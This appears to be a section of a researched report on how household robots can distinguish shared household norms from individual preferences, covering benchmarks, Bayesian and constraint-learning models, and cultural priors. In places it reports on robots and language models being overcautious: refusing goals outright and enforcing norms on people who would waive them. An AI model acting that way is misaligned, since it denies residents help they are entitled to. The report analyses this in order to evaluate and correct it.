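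| Interaction | Up to three rounds of planning | Usually 30 to 90 commands, with reactions from residents |
| Norms | General ones, such as queueing | One family's customs at Seollal |

The LUDIUS score is most comparable to NormAct's joint success with the rule stated, which was 50.6%. Even so, the two tests used different tasks and models, and no planner was tested on both. Newer models may well do better without being told the rule, but LUDIUS does not measure that.

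The software around a model also affects its score. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the three ordinary households with a minimal interface, and it passed 46.2% of episodes on average. With better tool descriptions, memory retrieval and a fuller prompt, the same model passed 79.5%. Without those tool descriptions, it often wrote a reply but didn't call the command to make the robot say it aloud.

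### Testing a household robot

Together, these studies suggest a test that Ana's family, or a manufacturer, could run. Take the charger example, with Dev awake in his room and no spare in the kitchen drawer. The spare has to go, because a robot that went to the drawer first would pass without paying any attention to Dev's door. The versions below are invented:

| What the robot is told | What it should do | Failure the version can reveal |
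|---|---|---|
| Only Ben's request | Knock and ask, or text Dev | It does not notice that the door matters |
| Also: "Respect people's privacy" | The same | It needs the exact rule |
| Also: "Knock and wait at closed bedroom doors" | The same | It does not act on a rule it has |
| Also: "In this house nobody knocks, so walk straight in" | Walk in without knocking | It follows custom instead of the household |
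| Also: "Dev says you can go in and take it" | Go in and take the charger | It is too cautious |

In NormAct, a norm applies in every scene, so a planner that always stayed out of rooms and never picked anything up would follow several of the norms perfectly. To catch a robot that is unnecessarily strict, a test also needs cases where the norm does not apply or where someone has waived it.

The goal and the norm need separate scores, plus a third for achieving both. Suppose three invented robots each attempt the version with the knocking rule 100 times:

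| Robot | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks in | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Knocks and asks | 80 | 100 | 80 |

Averaging the goal and norm scores would give the two useless robots 50 each. The joint score gives them zero, and the separate scores show what is wrong with each. The joint score has to be counted directly because it can't be calculated from the other two. If a robot reaches the goal in g% of trials and keeps the norm in n%, joint success can lie anywhere between g + n − 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of g and n. With 60% on each, it could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

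A refusal should count as a failure only when the robot had an acceptable way to reach the goal. Zhao and colleagues check this by storing, for each scene, a sequence of actions that satisfies both scores. If Dev were away and unreachable, the robot should tell Ben that it cannot get the charger. A test should include some cases like this and score them separately, or designers will have a reason to build robots that never give up.

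A test becomes less useful once designers train on it. Keeping whole norms out of training, as Li and colleagues did in NormGym, is better than testing with new pictures of the same eleven tasks, because a model could do well on those without having learned to notice norms in general.

### A test with physical robots

RoboCup@Home, an annual competition for household robots, has included a task called "Stickler for the Rules". A robot moves among guests in a mock home and looks for anyone breaking a house rule. RoboCup@Home's *Forms & Score Sheets* (2024) gives these points for each of up to four violations:

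| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Identify a guest who is breaking a rule | 100 |
| Make eye contact and politely explain what the guest should do | 100 |
| Confirm that the guest now follows the rule | 200 |
| Also explain which rule the guest was breaking (bonus) | 100 |
| Speak to a guest about a rule they are not breaking | −100 |

The robot also loses points if someone directs it to the guest or tells it which rule is at issue. According to the University of Bonn's *Bonner Haushaltsroboter sind Weltmeister*, enforcing house rules was one of ten tests at the 2024 world championship in Eindhoven, where 17 teams competed in the league's open class.

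Unlike the simulations, the task requires a physical robot to recognise violations with its own sensors. But it tests whether the robot can enforce rules on guests, and the score sheet has no penalty for a robot that breaks a house rule, so a robot could earn all 2,000 points while in a room it should not have entered.

The scoring is also lenient towards false accusations. A correct accusation can earn 500 points if the guest complies, while a wrong one loses 100. If guests comply, the robot gains points on average as long as more than one accusation in six is correct, though Dev would not keep a robot that was wrong about him five times out of six.

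The competition has since adopted new rules with five preliminary tests, which include welcoming visitors and folding laundry but not enforcing house rules (University of Bonn, 2026). A version for homes could reuse the mock rooms and give the robot an errand that is easier to complete by breaking a rule, scored as in the charger test.

### Simulated residents and model judges

The other results in this section depend on simulated people, who react more conveniently than real ones. In LUDIUS, a language model chooses residents' reactions, mostly from a list that the designers prepared for each episode. In the runs of two leading models, 84% of reactions came from these lists, the language model made up 10%, and the resident stayed silent in the other 6%. The made-up reactions changed whether an episode passed in only 6 of 1,500 cases, so they add little noise. The more serious problem is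 that the prepared reactions cover only what the designers expected, such as Ana complaining the next morning or Cleo encouraging the robot to break a rule for fun.

Kim and colleagues also gave each episode one appropriate outcome and a history in which the robot had always behaved correctly. In a real home, Dev would be less forgiving on Tuesday if the robot had woken him on Monday. Their software also identifies the speaker, so the model never has to infer whether Ben or Dev gave it permission.

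Using models as judges seems to be a smaller problem. NormAct uses GPT-4o-mini to judge cases where the score depends on what the planner said, as it does for private rooms and belongings. Its judgments matched a person's in 238 of 240 sampled cases, although that person could see which planner and which level of guidance each case came from. LUDIUS scores most episodes in the ordinary households from the simulator's records alone, and uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a judge where the outcome depends on the meaning of a reply. That judge matched the majority of three people on 46 of 50 items, about as often as the people matched one another.

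High agreement shows that the judge applies the written criteria as people would, but not that the criteria are right for a particular home. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the LUDIUS criteria, and people revised them. For the charger test, Dev should decide whether a knock was acceptable, because he is the one behind the door.

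## Telling a household norm from one person's preference

In LUDIUS, the robot receives household rules already labelled as rules, but Ana's remarks have no such label. When she tells the robot, "No shoes in the hall," she may be stating a norm that the whole household shares, or she may simply like a clean floor. If it is a norm, the robot can remind Dev's visitor to take his boots off, but if only Ana minds, the same reminder imposes her preference on Dev's guest.

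### Why wording does not settle it

Ana's sentence sounds like an order, but people often state their tastes that way, and software can make the two harder to tell apart. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* describes a user study of CLIPR, the method that questions a user and then writes rules. Asked about drinks with a meal, one participant answered "Cold, always," which CLIPR turned into "Always serve drinks cold." The rule doesn't specify whose drinks it covers. That works for a robot with one user, but in Ana's house the robot would also serve Ben's coffee cold at six in the morning.

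A norm can also be worded like a preference. Ben might say "we'd rather people knocked", which sounds like a mild wish, although everyone in the house would object if someone walked in without knocking. The word "we" is a better clue than the verb, but Ana may also say "we" about things that only she wants.

A robot's memory can make a household norm even harder to tell from one person's preference. The memory software that Kim and colleagues used with LUDIUS extracts preferences, schedules, house rules and the robot's own promises into one store, and tags each entry with the day the robot learned it. A home robot should also record who supplied each entry and whom it applies to.

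Current models are fairly good at remembering each person's preferences. In one LUDIUS episode, Margaret calls the blue bowl her usual one, Arthur calls the green bowl his, and Margaret later asks for "my usual bowl." The best models from six providers passed 87.4% of such memory episodes on average. But the bowl episode doesn't require a model to work out whether Arthur may eat from the blue bowl, which is the harder question in a shared kitchen.

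### Four tests

The robot can ask who has to follow a remark like Ana's, who may object when someone ignores it, who can make exceptions, and whether it applies to guests.

| Case | Binds | May object | Can waive it | Reaches guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shoes in the hall, as a household norm | Everyone, including Ana | Anyone in the house | A resident with a good reason | Yes |
| No shoes in the hall, as Ana's preference | Nobody, though others may oblige her | Ana | Ana | Only as a favour to her |
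| Ask Dev before moving his papers | Everyone except Dev | Anyone in the house | Dev | Yes |
| Cleo may not play her music in the kitchen, because Ana dislikes it | Cleo | Ana | Ana | Perhaps Cleo's friends |

Dev's papers are a hard case because the norm protects a preference. Dev is exempt from the norm and only he can waive it, so two of the tests make it look like a personal wish. Dev wants his papers to stay where he left them, and the whole household expects people to ask him before moving them. Cleo may tell Ben to put the papers back even though they aren't hers. Similarly, how close the robot may come to Cleo is her preference, but respecting that distance is a norm.

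The music rule is a preference that Ana imposes as a parent. Cleo can't ignore it, because Ana has authority over her, but nobody else expects anyone to follow it. The robot should treat it as a parent's instruction to her daughter and leave Dev's radio alone. The rule would start to become a household norm if Ben enforced it while Ana was out and Cleo complained when Dev turned his radio up.

Each test can give the wrong answer when used alone. Ben may let a plumber keep his boots on even though taking shoes off is a household norm, not just Ben's preference. A rule about whose turn it is to put the bins out doesn't apply to guests, but it is still a household norm.

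The most informative test is probably who objects. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning, generic in scope, encourages it or discourages the alternative. It adds that people outside an interaction still judge whether it is appropriate, and may want to sanction it. An objection from someone with nothing at stake is therefore good evidence of a norm. Ben's objection to shoes would be weaker evidence if he mopped the hall, because he would have a personal reason to object.

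### A household level and a person level

A hierarchical Bayesian model puts this reasoning into numbers. It is called hierarchical because beliefs about the household shape beliefs about each person, which in turn predict what that person does. Let N be 1 if the household has a norm against shoes in the hall and 0 if it doesn't. Let mᵢ be 1 if person i minds shoes there, for any reason, and let oᵢ be 1 if that person objects on seeing a guest's shoes. With invented numbers, the model is:

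- Household level: P(N = 1) = 0.5
- Person level: P(mᵢ = 1 | N = 1) = 1 and P(mᵢ = 1 | N = 0) = qᵢ
- Behaviour: P(oᵢ = 1 | mᵢ) = 0.6 mᵢ

If there is a norm, everyone minds. If there isn't, person i may still mind as a matter of taste, with probability qᵢ. Anyone who minds objects 60% of the time, and nobody else objects. The robot adds up the two possibilities for each person and multiplies across people:

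P(N | o) ∝ P(N) × ∏ᵢ Σ P(mᵢ | N) P(oᵢ | mᵢ), where the sum runs over mᵢ = 0 and mᵢ = 1

Ana's remark has already shown that she minds, so q is 1 for her. For Ben and Cleo, suppose q is 1/6, which makes the chance of an objection without a norm 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. Each row of the table starts again from even odds:

| Evidence | Probability with a norm | Probability without one | Probability of a norm afterwards |
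|---|---|---|---|
| Ana objects | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Ana objects ten times | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| Ben objects | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Ben sees the shoes and says nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Ben objects to two guests | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Ben and Cleo each object once | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Ana is equally likely to object whether the household has a norm or she just has a preference of her own. Further objections from her only confirm that she minds, and no number of them can help the robot tell which explanation is right.

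Ben's second objection doesn't raise the probability of a household norm either. His first already showed that he minds, and he would object again even if he simply dislikes grit. A model without the person level would treat the second objection as new evidence and raise the probability to 0.97. With the person level, only an objection from someone else can raise it that far.

At the same time, the model updates the probability that Ben minds. This probability is 0.58 before he reacts and falls to 0.36 if he says nothing.

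The result depends heavily on q. If the hall had a pale carpet and each person were 90% likely to mind shoes on it even without a norm, Ben's objection would raise the probability of a norm only to 0.53. The model also assumes that people react independently. If Ben would object 40% of the time just to keep the peace when Ana is in the room, his objection in front of her would put the probability of a norm at only 0.60. The robot learns more from what he does while she is away. It could also ask him whether he would say anything to a friend who wore shoes in the hall while Ana was away.

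A third level, for the culture around the household, could supply the starting odds.

### Learning what everyone avoids

The robot can also compare what people avoid. Scobee and Sastry's method, used earlier to explain Ana's detour round the study, tends to forbid too much when it learns from only one task. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) address this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* by learning a single constraint from many tasks. For example, a person making toast and a person washing up have different goals, but both avoid breaking the plates, so the robot can learn that constraint from both tasks.

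Their method, multi-task inverse constraint learning, works as a game between a planner and a component that proposes constraints:

1. Start with a guess at the constraint c.
2. For each task k, find the plan πₖ that earns the most reward while satisfying c.
3. Compare these plans with the demonstrations, πₖᴱ, and choose a new c that the planner's own plans violate far more than the demonstrations do.
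4. Repeat, and keep the constraint that does best on demonstrations set aside for checking.

Leaving out a term that stabilises the choice, step 3 picks the c that maximises

Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)]

where J(π, c) is the expected total violation of c under plan π. The sum favours a constraint that explains what the demonstrators gave up in every task, since behaviour that any of them showed counts against forbidding it.

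They tested this with a simulated walking robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through for a penalty. The demonstrations covered ten tasks with different start and end points. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

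A natural way to apply this in a home is to compare people instead of tasks. Whatever Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev all avoid, even when it would be convenient, becomes a constraint, and whatever varies between them becomes part of each person's reward. This goes beyond the work of Kim, Swamy and colleagues, whose method is given the reward for each task and learns only the constraint. Their demonstrators were also simulated agents trained with the true walls. A home robot would have to learn the rewards too. It could then explain why everyone goes barefoot in the hall by either a shared constraint or four individual preferences, and the demonstrations might fit both equally well.

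Even with known rewards, the data may not be enough to identify the constraint. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), which earlier posed the problem of a constraint shared across tasks, analyses which parts of such a constraint can be learned from demonstrations. Its method can guarantee an underestimate of what is forbidden, so a robot using it would sometimes treat forbidden actions as allowed. Kim, Swamy and colleagues show that identifying a constraint exactly can take as many distinct demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, so a home with 1,000 states and ten actions could need 10,000 demonstrators. They argue that a robot seldom needs to identify the constraint exactly, because after learning from enough tasks of the usual kinds, it will behave safely on average in new ones.

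Replacing tasks with people creates three further difficulties in a home:

- **There are few people.** Suppose each resident has an even chance of never doing some harmless, convenient thing, such as eating on the sofa. All four will avoid it with probability 1/16, so out of 100 such things the robot would wrongly forbid about six. With twenty residents it would almost never make this mistake.
- **They share tastes.** If nobody in the family likes the cold cellar, all of them will take the long way round it, but none would object to a guest who cut through.
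- **They have unequal power.** Dev may stay out of the living room in the evening because he feels that a lodger isn't welcome. Since the family sit there, the robot sees behaviour that varies and concludes that Dev prefers his own room. And if Ben wears his shoes in the hall because nobody dares to object, the shoe norm also varies, and the robot files it under taste.

The robot would also miss the norm about Dev's papers, because Dev moves them every day. It can learn the norm only if it describes the action in terms of who owns the papers, as moving another person's papers without asking.

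### Systems that learn only preferences

Many household systems avoid the problem by learning for one person at a time. TidyBot (2023) is a clear example. As *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* describes it, a language model summarises a few examples of one user's choices into general rules, which the robot applies to new cases. All four tests point to a preference here, because the rules bind only the robot while it works for that user, and nobody else can object to them or waive them. This design is sensible for putting away Ana's jumpers, but it would go wrong with the family's shared saucepans, because the examples don't show that Ben and Cleo have to find the pans too.

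CLIPR learns rules of the same kind. With 30 participants aged 18 to 30, it chose the preferred action in 84.0% of familiar kitchen scenarios, compared with 69.5% and 61.4% for two other interactive methods. The scores were closer on less familiar scenarios, where CLIPR scored 87.3% and the others 85.3% and 80.5%. Nearly all the participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences, which is the right test for a preference but not for a household norm.

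As a safeguard, CLIPR rejects any revised rule that lowers accuracy on decisions it has already processed, which could cause trouble in a shared home. If Ana had trained it to serve cold drinks and Ben then asked for hot coffee, a general rule to serve hot drinks would fail on Ana's earlier requests. CLIPR would reject that rule unless it specified the person.

*PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does include several users. It simulates households of three people who disagree about things such as a comfortable temperature, and whose commands get shorter as they become familiar with the assistant. By the fourth version of a command, a user just mentions the air conditioner and leaves the assistant to remember the rest. Even models that could retrieve past conversations, including GPT-4o, did worse on the short commands than on complete ones. The assistant has to recall the right person's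 setting, but it never has to work out whether the household has a rule about who may change the thermostat. Shan and colleagues formed each household by drawing three users at random, so its members had no history of living together from which such a rule could have developed.

A robot that learns preferences can also mistake a household norm for a personal preference. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that learns what help a person wants by comparing the physical and mental demands of the tasks they do alone with those of the tasks they hand over. This requires no extra effort from the user. But Cleo may wash her own plate every evening because the household expects it. The robot would take this as evidence that she doesn't want help with washing up, even though she would gladly hand it over if the norm allowed.

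### Weighing the two errors

A robot can mistake one resident's preference for a rule that applies to everyone, or treat a shared rule as optional. Which error is worse depends on what the robot is about to do. Suppose it is deciding whether to remind a guest about a norm. On an invented scale of harm, reminding the guest about a norm that doesn't exist scores 6 because it causes embarrassment, while staying silent about a real one scores 2 because a resident has to speak up instead. The robot should then remind the guest only if the probability that the norm exists is above 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.

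For its own dirty wheels, however, the robot gets a 1-point penalty for wiping them unnecessarily and a 5-point penalty for breaking a real norm. It should therefore wipe them whenever there is more than a 1/6 probability that the norm is real.

| Evidence so far | Probability of a norm | Wipe its own wheels | Remind guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben said nothing | 0.31 | Yes | No |
| Only Ana has objected | 0.50 | Yes | No |
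| Ben objected | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |

So the robot should follow a possible norm itself well before it asks anyone else to. If the norm turns out to be only Ana's preference, little is lost, because clean wheels still please her. For the same reason, it is better for the robot to ask Dev before moving his papers, even when it is unsure that the house requires this.

Language models may tend to impose rules. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models' judgments with people's in cases where a cultural norm conflicted with a personal preference. In everyday matters of privacy, autonomy and practicality, people often favoured the preference where the models enforced the norm. The models recognised the norm but misjudged how negotiable it was. The models were most likely to relax it when both people shared the preference, and gave less weight to one person's wish alone. The study covered cultural norms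 rather than household ones, but a robot with the same tendency would probably be too quick to correct Dev's visitor.

Enforcing one person's preference as a household norm also makes the robot's evidence unreliable. If the robot tells everyone to take their shoes off and they do, their compliance looks like evidence of a norm. The robot should therefore not count compliance that follows its own reminders. The opposite mistake, treating a real norm as optional, can weaken the norm. If people follow norms only if others do too, as Bicchieri argues, a robot that tracks mud through the hall every day gives them a reason to stop taking their shoes off.

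### Whether norms are aggregated preferences

The model above keeps norms and preferences at separate levels. Someone might object that the household level is unnecessary, and that a norm is only what you get by adding up what people want. The formal argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If every person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the robot's do too, and the robot favours any option that everyone favours, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

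U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Suppose Dev is out and his papers cover the kitchen table. Clearing them away is worth 3 points to Ana, 2 to Ben, 1 to Cleo and −5 to Dev. A robot that weights everyone equally gets a total of +1, so it moves the papers without asking, even though the household's norm forbids this.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject aggregated preferences as the target for AI systems in general. One of their arguments is that "preference" can mean what would benefit a person, what they think best all things considered, or how they answer a particular question, and these may differ. Suppose Ana says yes when asked whether she would like the table clear, and yes again when asked whether people should check with Dev before moving his papers. Only her second answer is about the norm, and a robot can't learn that norm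 by adding up people's answers to the first question.

They give a similar example about copyright. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, yet it may be right to give the copyright holders a veto. Dev has a small veto of this kind over his papers. They see preferences as evidence about norms and values, and think a system should follow standards the people affected could agree on. The system still has to learn each user's preferences, but they treat that as a separate job. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that preference data collected once doesn't change as people and circumstances do.

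*Normative active inference* (2025) offers a reply by modelling norms as preferences that depend on context. Its simulated agent faces a conflict in traffic, and an observation about the situation can reverse its preference so that it yields when it ought to. The paper argues that this approach can represent any norm that permits or forbids a behaviour depending on a recognisable context. Individuals can differ in how firmly they hold each preference. In Ana's kitchen, the designer could set a penalty of, say, 20 for moving someone's papers without asking. The total would then fall from +1 to −19, and the robot would leave the papers alone.

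The reply is right that a planner can represent a norm as a penalty. But the designer had to know the norm before choosing the penalty, so the example doesn't show that a robot could derive the norm by adding up wishes. Like any finite penalty, this one can also be outweighed. If Ana were expecting her parents for dinner and clearing the table became worth 25 points to her, the total would be +3 and the robot would move the papers. Ana's stronger wish gives her a reason to phone Dev, but she would still need his permission.

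Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with their own view, which is that people may not reach an agreement. They suggest using standards that people would hypothetically agree to. In a home, the robot would have to guess what the four residents would settle on, and its best evidence would often be what each of them wants. Preferences also change norms over time, since a household in which everyone comes to hate the shoe rule will eventually drop it. Neither view by itself resolves an ongoing conflict between residents.

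Under the two views, the robot should behave differently when Ana says she no longer cares about shoes. If the rule was only her preference, it no longer applies. On the aggregation view, the robot removes her preference from the total and checks whether the rest still favours bare feet. If the rule was a household norm, the robot should keep its wheels clean and find out whether Ben and Cleo still expect it.

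## Adjusting to cultural differences

The earlier model of the shoe rule started from even odds, as though the robot had no information about other households. With data on how homes like Ana's treat shoes, the robot could start from a more accurate estimate. "Like Ana's" usually means homes whose residents share a nationality or say they belong to the same culture. Group membership is useful evidence only if groups differ a lot and people within each group differ less.

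### Distance between people

The distance people keep in conversation is one of the most widely measured cultural differences. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, gave 8,943 people in 42 countries a drawing of two figures on a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined being one of the figures and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation. On average, they marked 135 cm for a stranger, 92 cm for an acquaintance and 32 cm for someone close to them.

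Countries differed at all three distances, but they didn't divide neatly into close and distant cultures. The anthropologist Edward Hall had proposed such a division in 1966, with southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries as close cultures and northern Europe, North America and Asia as distant ones. In the survey, the distance people wanted from strangers correlated fairly weakly (0.38) with the distance they wanted from people close to them. Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers, as MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) reported, but were among the closest with people they knew well. A robot that used a single distance for Romanians would get one of these cases wrong, and the robot itself stops being a stranger over its first months in a home. The Romanian sample also included only 56 people, 48 of them women.

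Sorokowska and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predicted the distances. The effects they found were small:

| Difference | From a stranger | From an acquaintance | From someone close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | 3.7 cm farther | 2.7 cm farther | No clear effect |
| 40 years older | No clear effect | 3 cm farther | 3 cm farther |
| Average temperature 10 degrees higher | 8 cm closer | No clear effect | 13 cm farther |

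A country's level of development and its collectivism had no clear effect. These figures come from marks on a drawing of two people, so they may not match how people behave, especially towards a robot. They also date from 2013, and preferred distances rose by about half worldwide during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Acceptance and initiative

A real difference between two national averages can still be of little use for predicting what one person wants. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a street-cleaning robot and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Germans averaged 5.74 and the Japanese 5.44, which contradicts the popular idea that people in Japan are especially fond of robots.

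The standard deviations were 1.52 and 1.25, so the gap is only about a fifth of the typical spread within a country. Nationality accounts for roughly 1% of the variation. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen German would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 56% of the time. The largest gap was in how emotionally threatening people found the robot, where nationality accounts for only about 7% of the variation. These results concern a robot in the street, and people may disagree more about one in their home.

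Evidence on how much a robot should do without being asked is more limited, and it is mixed. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which preferences about robot autonomy differed between participants from the United States and China, and a study in which people's own cultural values predicted their social inclusion of robots better than their nationality did. In the paper's own survey, 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile rated four kinds of care robot. Caregivers in all three countries were generally positive, especially about robots for logistics and heavy physical work, but less so about tasks that need a lot of personal contact. Whether someone wants a robot to tidy their desk unasked probably depends more on the task than on their nationality.

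For *From Rights to Rites* (2026), Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who worked on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, mostly in India and the UK. The paper uses "rights" for the requirements of law, safety and company policy, and "rites" for a household's norms of care, privacy, hierarchy and respect. One participant's team had to announce that a device was recording, and softened the wording to keep it polite. Other participants treated a user's long silence as a sign that the device had overstepped.

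Vishwarupe and colleagues repeat a common generalisation, that people in collectivist settings may take unrequested help as attentiveness while people in individualist ones may find it invasive. However, they did not interview people as residents, so their study can't show how often this is true. The interviews are better evidence of how designers handle such differences. Designers limit what the device may do alone, make its actions reversible and have it ask for permission. A household robot could do all of this without information about where its owners come from.

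### CARESSES

CARESSES, a joint European and Japanese project that began in 2017, tried to build cultural knowledge into a robot that cares for older people. According to *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017), a culturally competent robot should have knowledge of what a group has in common and allow for how this varies among individuals.

*Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019) describes how a robot can store cultural knowledge in three layers. The first holds concepts, such as drinking tea at breakfast, the second holds information and statistics about each culture, and the third holds what the robot has learned about the person. An algorithm uses the cultural information to guide what the robot tries to find out about the person. A Bayesian network, which links related beliefs by probabilities, then uses each answer to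 update the robot's estimates on connected topics. For example, if a resident turned out to dislike tea, the robot could also lower its estimate that she wanted biscuits with it. A preliminary evaluation with 159 Italian and German volunteers covered 122 habits, attitudes and norms.

The project ended with a trial in care homes in England and Japan, reported in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021). The 33 residents who completed the trial identified themselves as English (15), Indian (15) or Japanese (3). Those who received a Pepper robot had it for up to 18 hours over two weeks.

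The culturally competent robot began with a database for the resident's culture. It might wave to an English resident and bring up football. In the second week, it adapted to the resident's own answers and extended them to related topics. The control robot also adapted in the second week, but it started from a generic database and didn't extend what it learned. It might greet the same resident with a bow and ask about sumo wrestling. A third group received no robot. The table gives average emotional wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100:

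| Group | Residents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culturally competent robot | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Control robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The difference between the culturally competent robot and no robot was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but most of it came from the decline among residents without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of these residents may have been disappointed not to get one. This was the only one of twelve outcomes to reach significance in that comparison. If the twelve were independent, at least one would reach significance by chance 46% of the time.

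The comparison between the two robots matters most here because only it isolates the effect of the cultural knowledge. None of the differences the paper reports between them was significant. By the end, residents rated the culturally competent robot's cultural competence at 22.4 out of 28 and the control robot's at 21.3. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It also tested mainly greetings and conversation. The robot stayed where the researchers put it, at a distance the residents chose, so the results don't show whose room it may enter or whether it should clean its wheels.

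### Cultural knowledge in language models

A newer robot would get most of its cultural knowledge from a language model instead of a hand-built database. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such models adjust their judgments to a culture. The model reads about 2,600 short descriptions of everyday etiquette from 75 countries and judges whether someone's behaviour in each is socially acceptable. Some versions of the test give the model the country or a general value, while others give it the exact rule.

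Even when given the exact rule, the best model was right less than 82% of the time, compared with more than 95% for people. With vaguer help, accuracy fell below 60%. The models adapted better to English-speaking cultures than to those of the Global South, and they recognised acceptable behaviour more reliably than unacceptable behaviour. A household robot with this second weakness would miss violations, including its own. Current models would probably score higher on average, but that average could hide the same gap between cultures.

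Models can also apply cultural knowledge too rigidly. The more recent *Whose Norms?* found that they often did so when a norm conflicted with a personal preference.

The most useful test for a household robot would tell the model which country it is in, give it evidence that this particular home does the opposite of what is customary there, and check whether the model follows the home's practice. Kim and colleagues' reversed Lunar New Year customs test this only partly, because the models received the household's rule in writing. A robot in Ana's home would usually have to work out the rule from what it saw, such as the shoes in the hall.

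### Culture as a prior

The robot can treat information about a culture as a prior that the household's behaviour gradually replaces. Let m be the share of homes in the group that follow a custom, and let s be the strength of the prior, measured in observations. If the robot then sees n occasions in this home, and people follow the custom on k of them, the expected rate is:

(s × m + k) / (s + n)

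Suppose that 90% of homes in a group take shoes off at the door, but the robot sees people keep their shoes on in Ana's hall every time. With these invented numbers, the expectation that the next person will take their shoes off is:

| Strength of the prior | After 1 contrary observation | After 6 | Observations needed to fall below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 4 |
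| 40 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 33 |

The right strength for the prior depends on how much homes in the group differ. An average of 90% could mean that people in every home take their shoes off nine times out of ten. Six people wearing shoes would then be unusual for that home, and a strong prior would be right. The same average could also mean that people always take their shoes off in nine homes out of ten and never do in the tenth. In that case, seeing one person wear shoes indoors is almost enough to show that the home is one where shoes stay on, and even a strength of four is too high. Shoe customs are surely closer to the second case.

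A survey of 10,000 homes would make the 90% average very precise, but it would not make Ana's home any more typical. If a designer set s to 10,000 because the survey was that large, the family could not, in practice, correct the robot by example.

The robot should also be careful about how it counts observations. Six guests who keep their shoes on at one party are closer to one observation than to six. If Ana tells the robot that people keep their shoes on in this house, her statement should replace the prior, subject to what the others say, rather than count as one observation against forty.

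### Homes with mixed backgrounds

Suppose Ana grew up where 90% of homes take shoes off and Ben grew up where 30% do. Most couples like them will have adopted one custom or the other, so few will take their shoes off 60% of the time, which is what a robot would expect if it simply averaged the two rates.

The robot can instead keep both priors, each with a strength of four and equally likely to apply. If the next two people take their shoes off, the robot's expectation of shoe removal rises to 0.88, compared with 0.73 for an averaged prior of the same strength. The two-prior version learns faster because each observation is also evidence of whose custom the household has adopted.

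This still assumes that the whole house follows one custom. The family might take shoes off only upstairs, or only when Ana's parents visit. Cleo may have habits that came from neither parent. Dev's background may suggest how to greet him, but because he is a lodger, it is weak evidence of the household's customs in the hall. The robot should therefore link cultural information to a person when it concerns only that person, as with greetings and distance, and to the household when it concerns a shared space. The CARESSES trial avoided this problem because each resident had a single room and named one main culture.

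### Is this stereotyping?

*S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) describes a greeting robot for events that reads a visitor's badge and looks up their nationality in a table of gestures. It bows to visitors from Japan, makes a namaste gesture to those from India and nods to those from Nigeria. The robot doesn't guess anyone's culture from their appearance, and it nods politely when it has no record. But the table assigns the same gesture to more than a billion Indians of several religions. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they have done no user studies and that a machine performing a bow may seem patronising. They suggest letting visitors choose a greeting when they register, which would make the table unnecessary for anyone who did.

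The objection applies even when the statistics are accurate. A robot that starts from a group's average will suit a typical household from the first day, but an unusual household has to keep correcting it. With a prior of strength 40, Ana's family would have to correct the robot 33 times before it expected shoes in the hall, only because of where they came from. People who left a country partly to escape its customs would resent this even more.

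Defenders of cultural priors can reply that a robot without a stated prior still has an unstated one. The CARESSES control robot had no information about a resident's culture, but opening the conversation with a bow and a question about sumo was still a guess. A language model that isn't told the country still has defaults from its training text, and the *NormAd* results suggest that these suit some countries better than others. Stating the prior lets Ana inspect and change it, when she might otherwise never discover it.

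A robot needs some defaults before it knows a household's norms, but that doesn't mean it should base them on nationality. For many norms, it can choose the default that does the least harm if it is wrong. A robot that keeps its wheels clean, knocks before entering a room and leaves people a little extra space will offend very few people anywhere. Where no default is safe, such as whether to call a resident's mother by her first name, the robot can ask.

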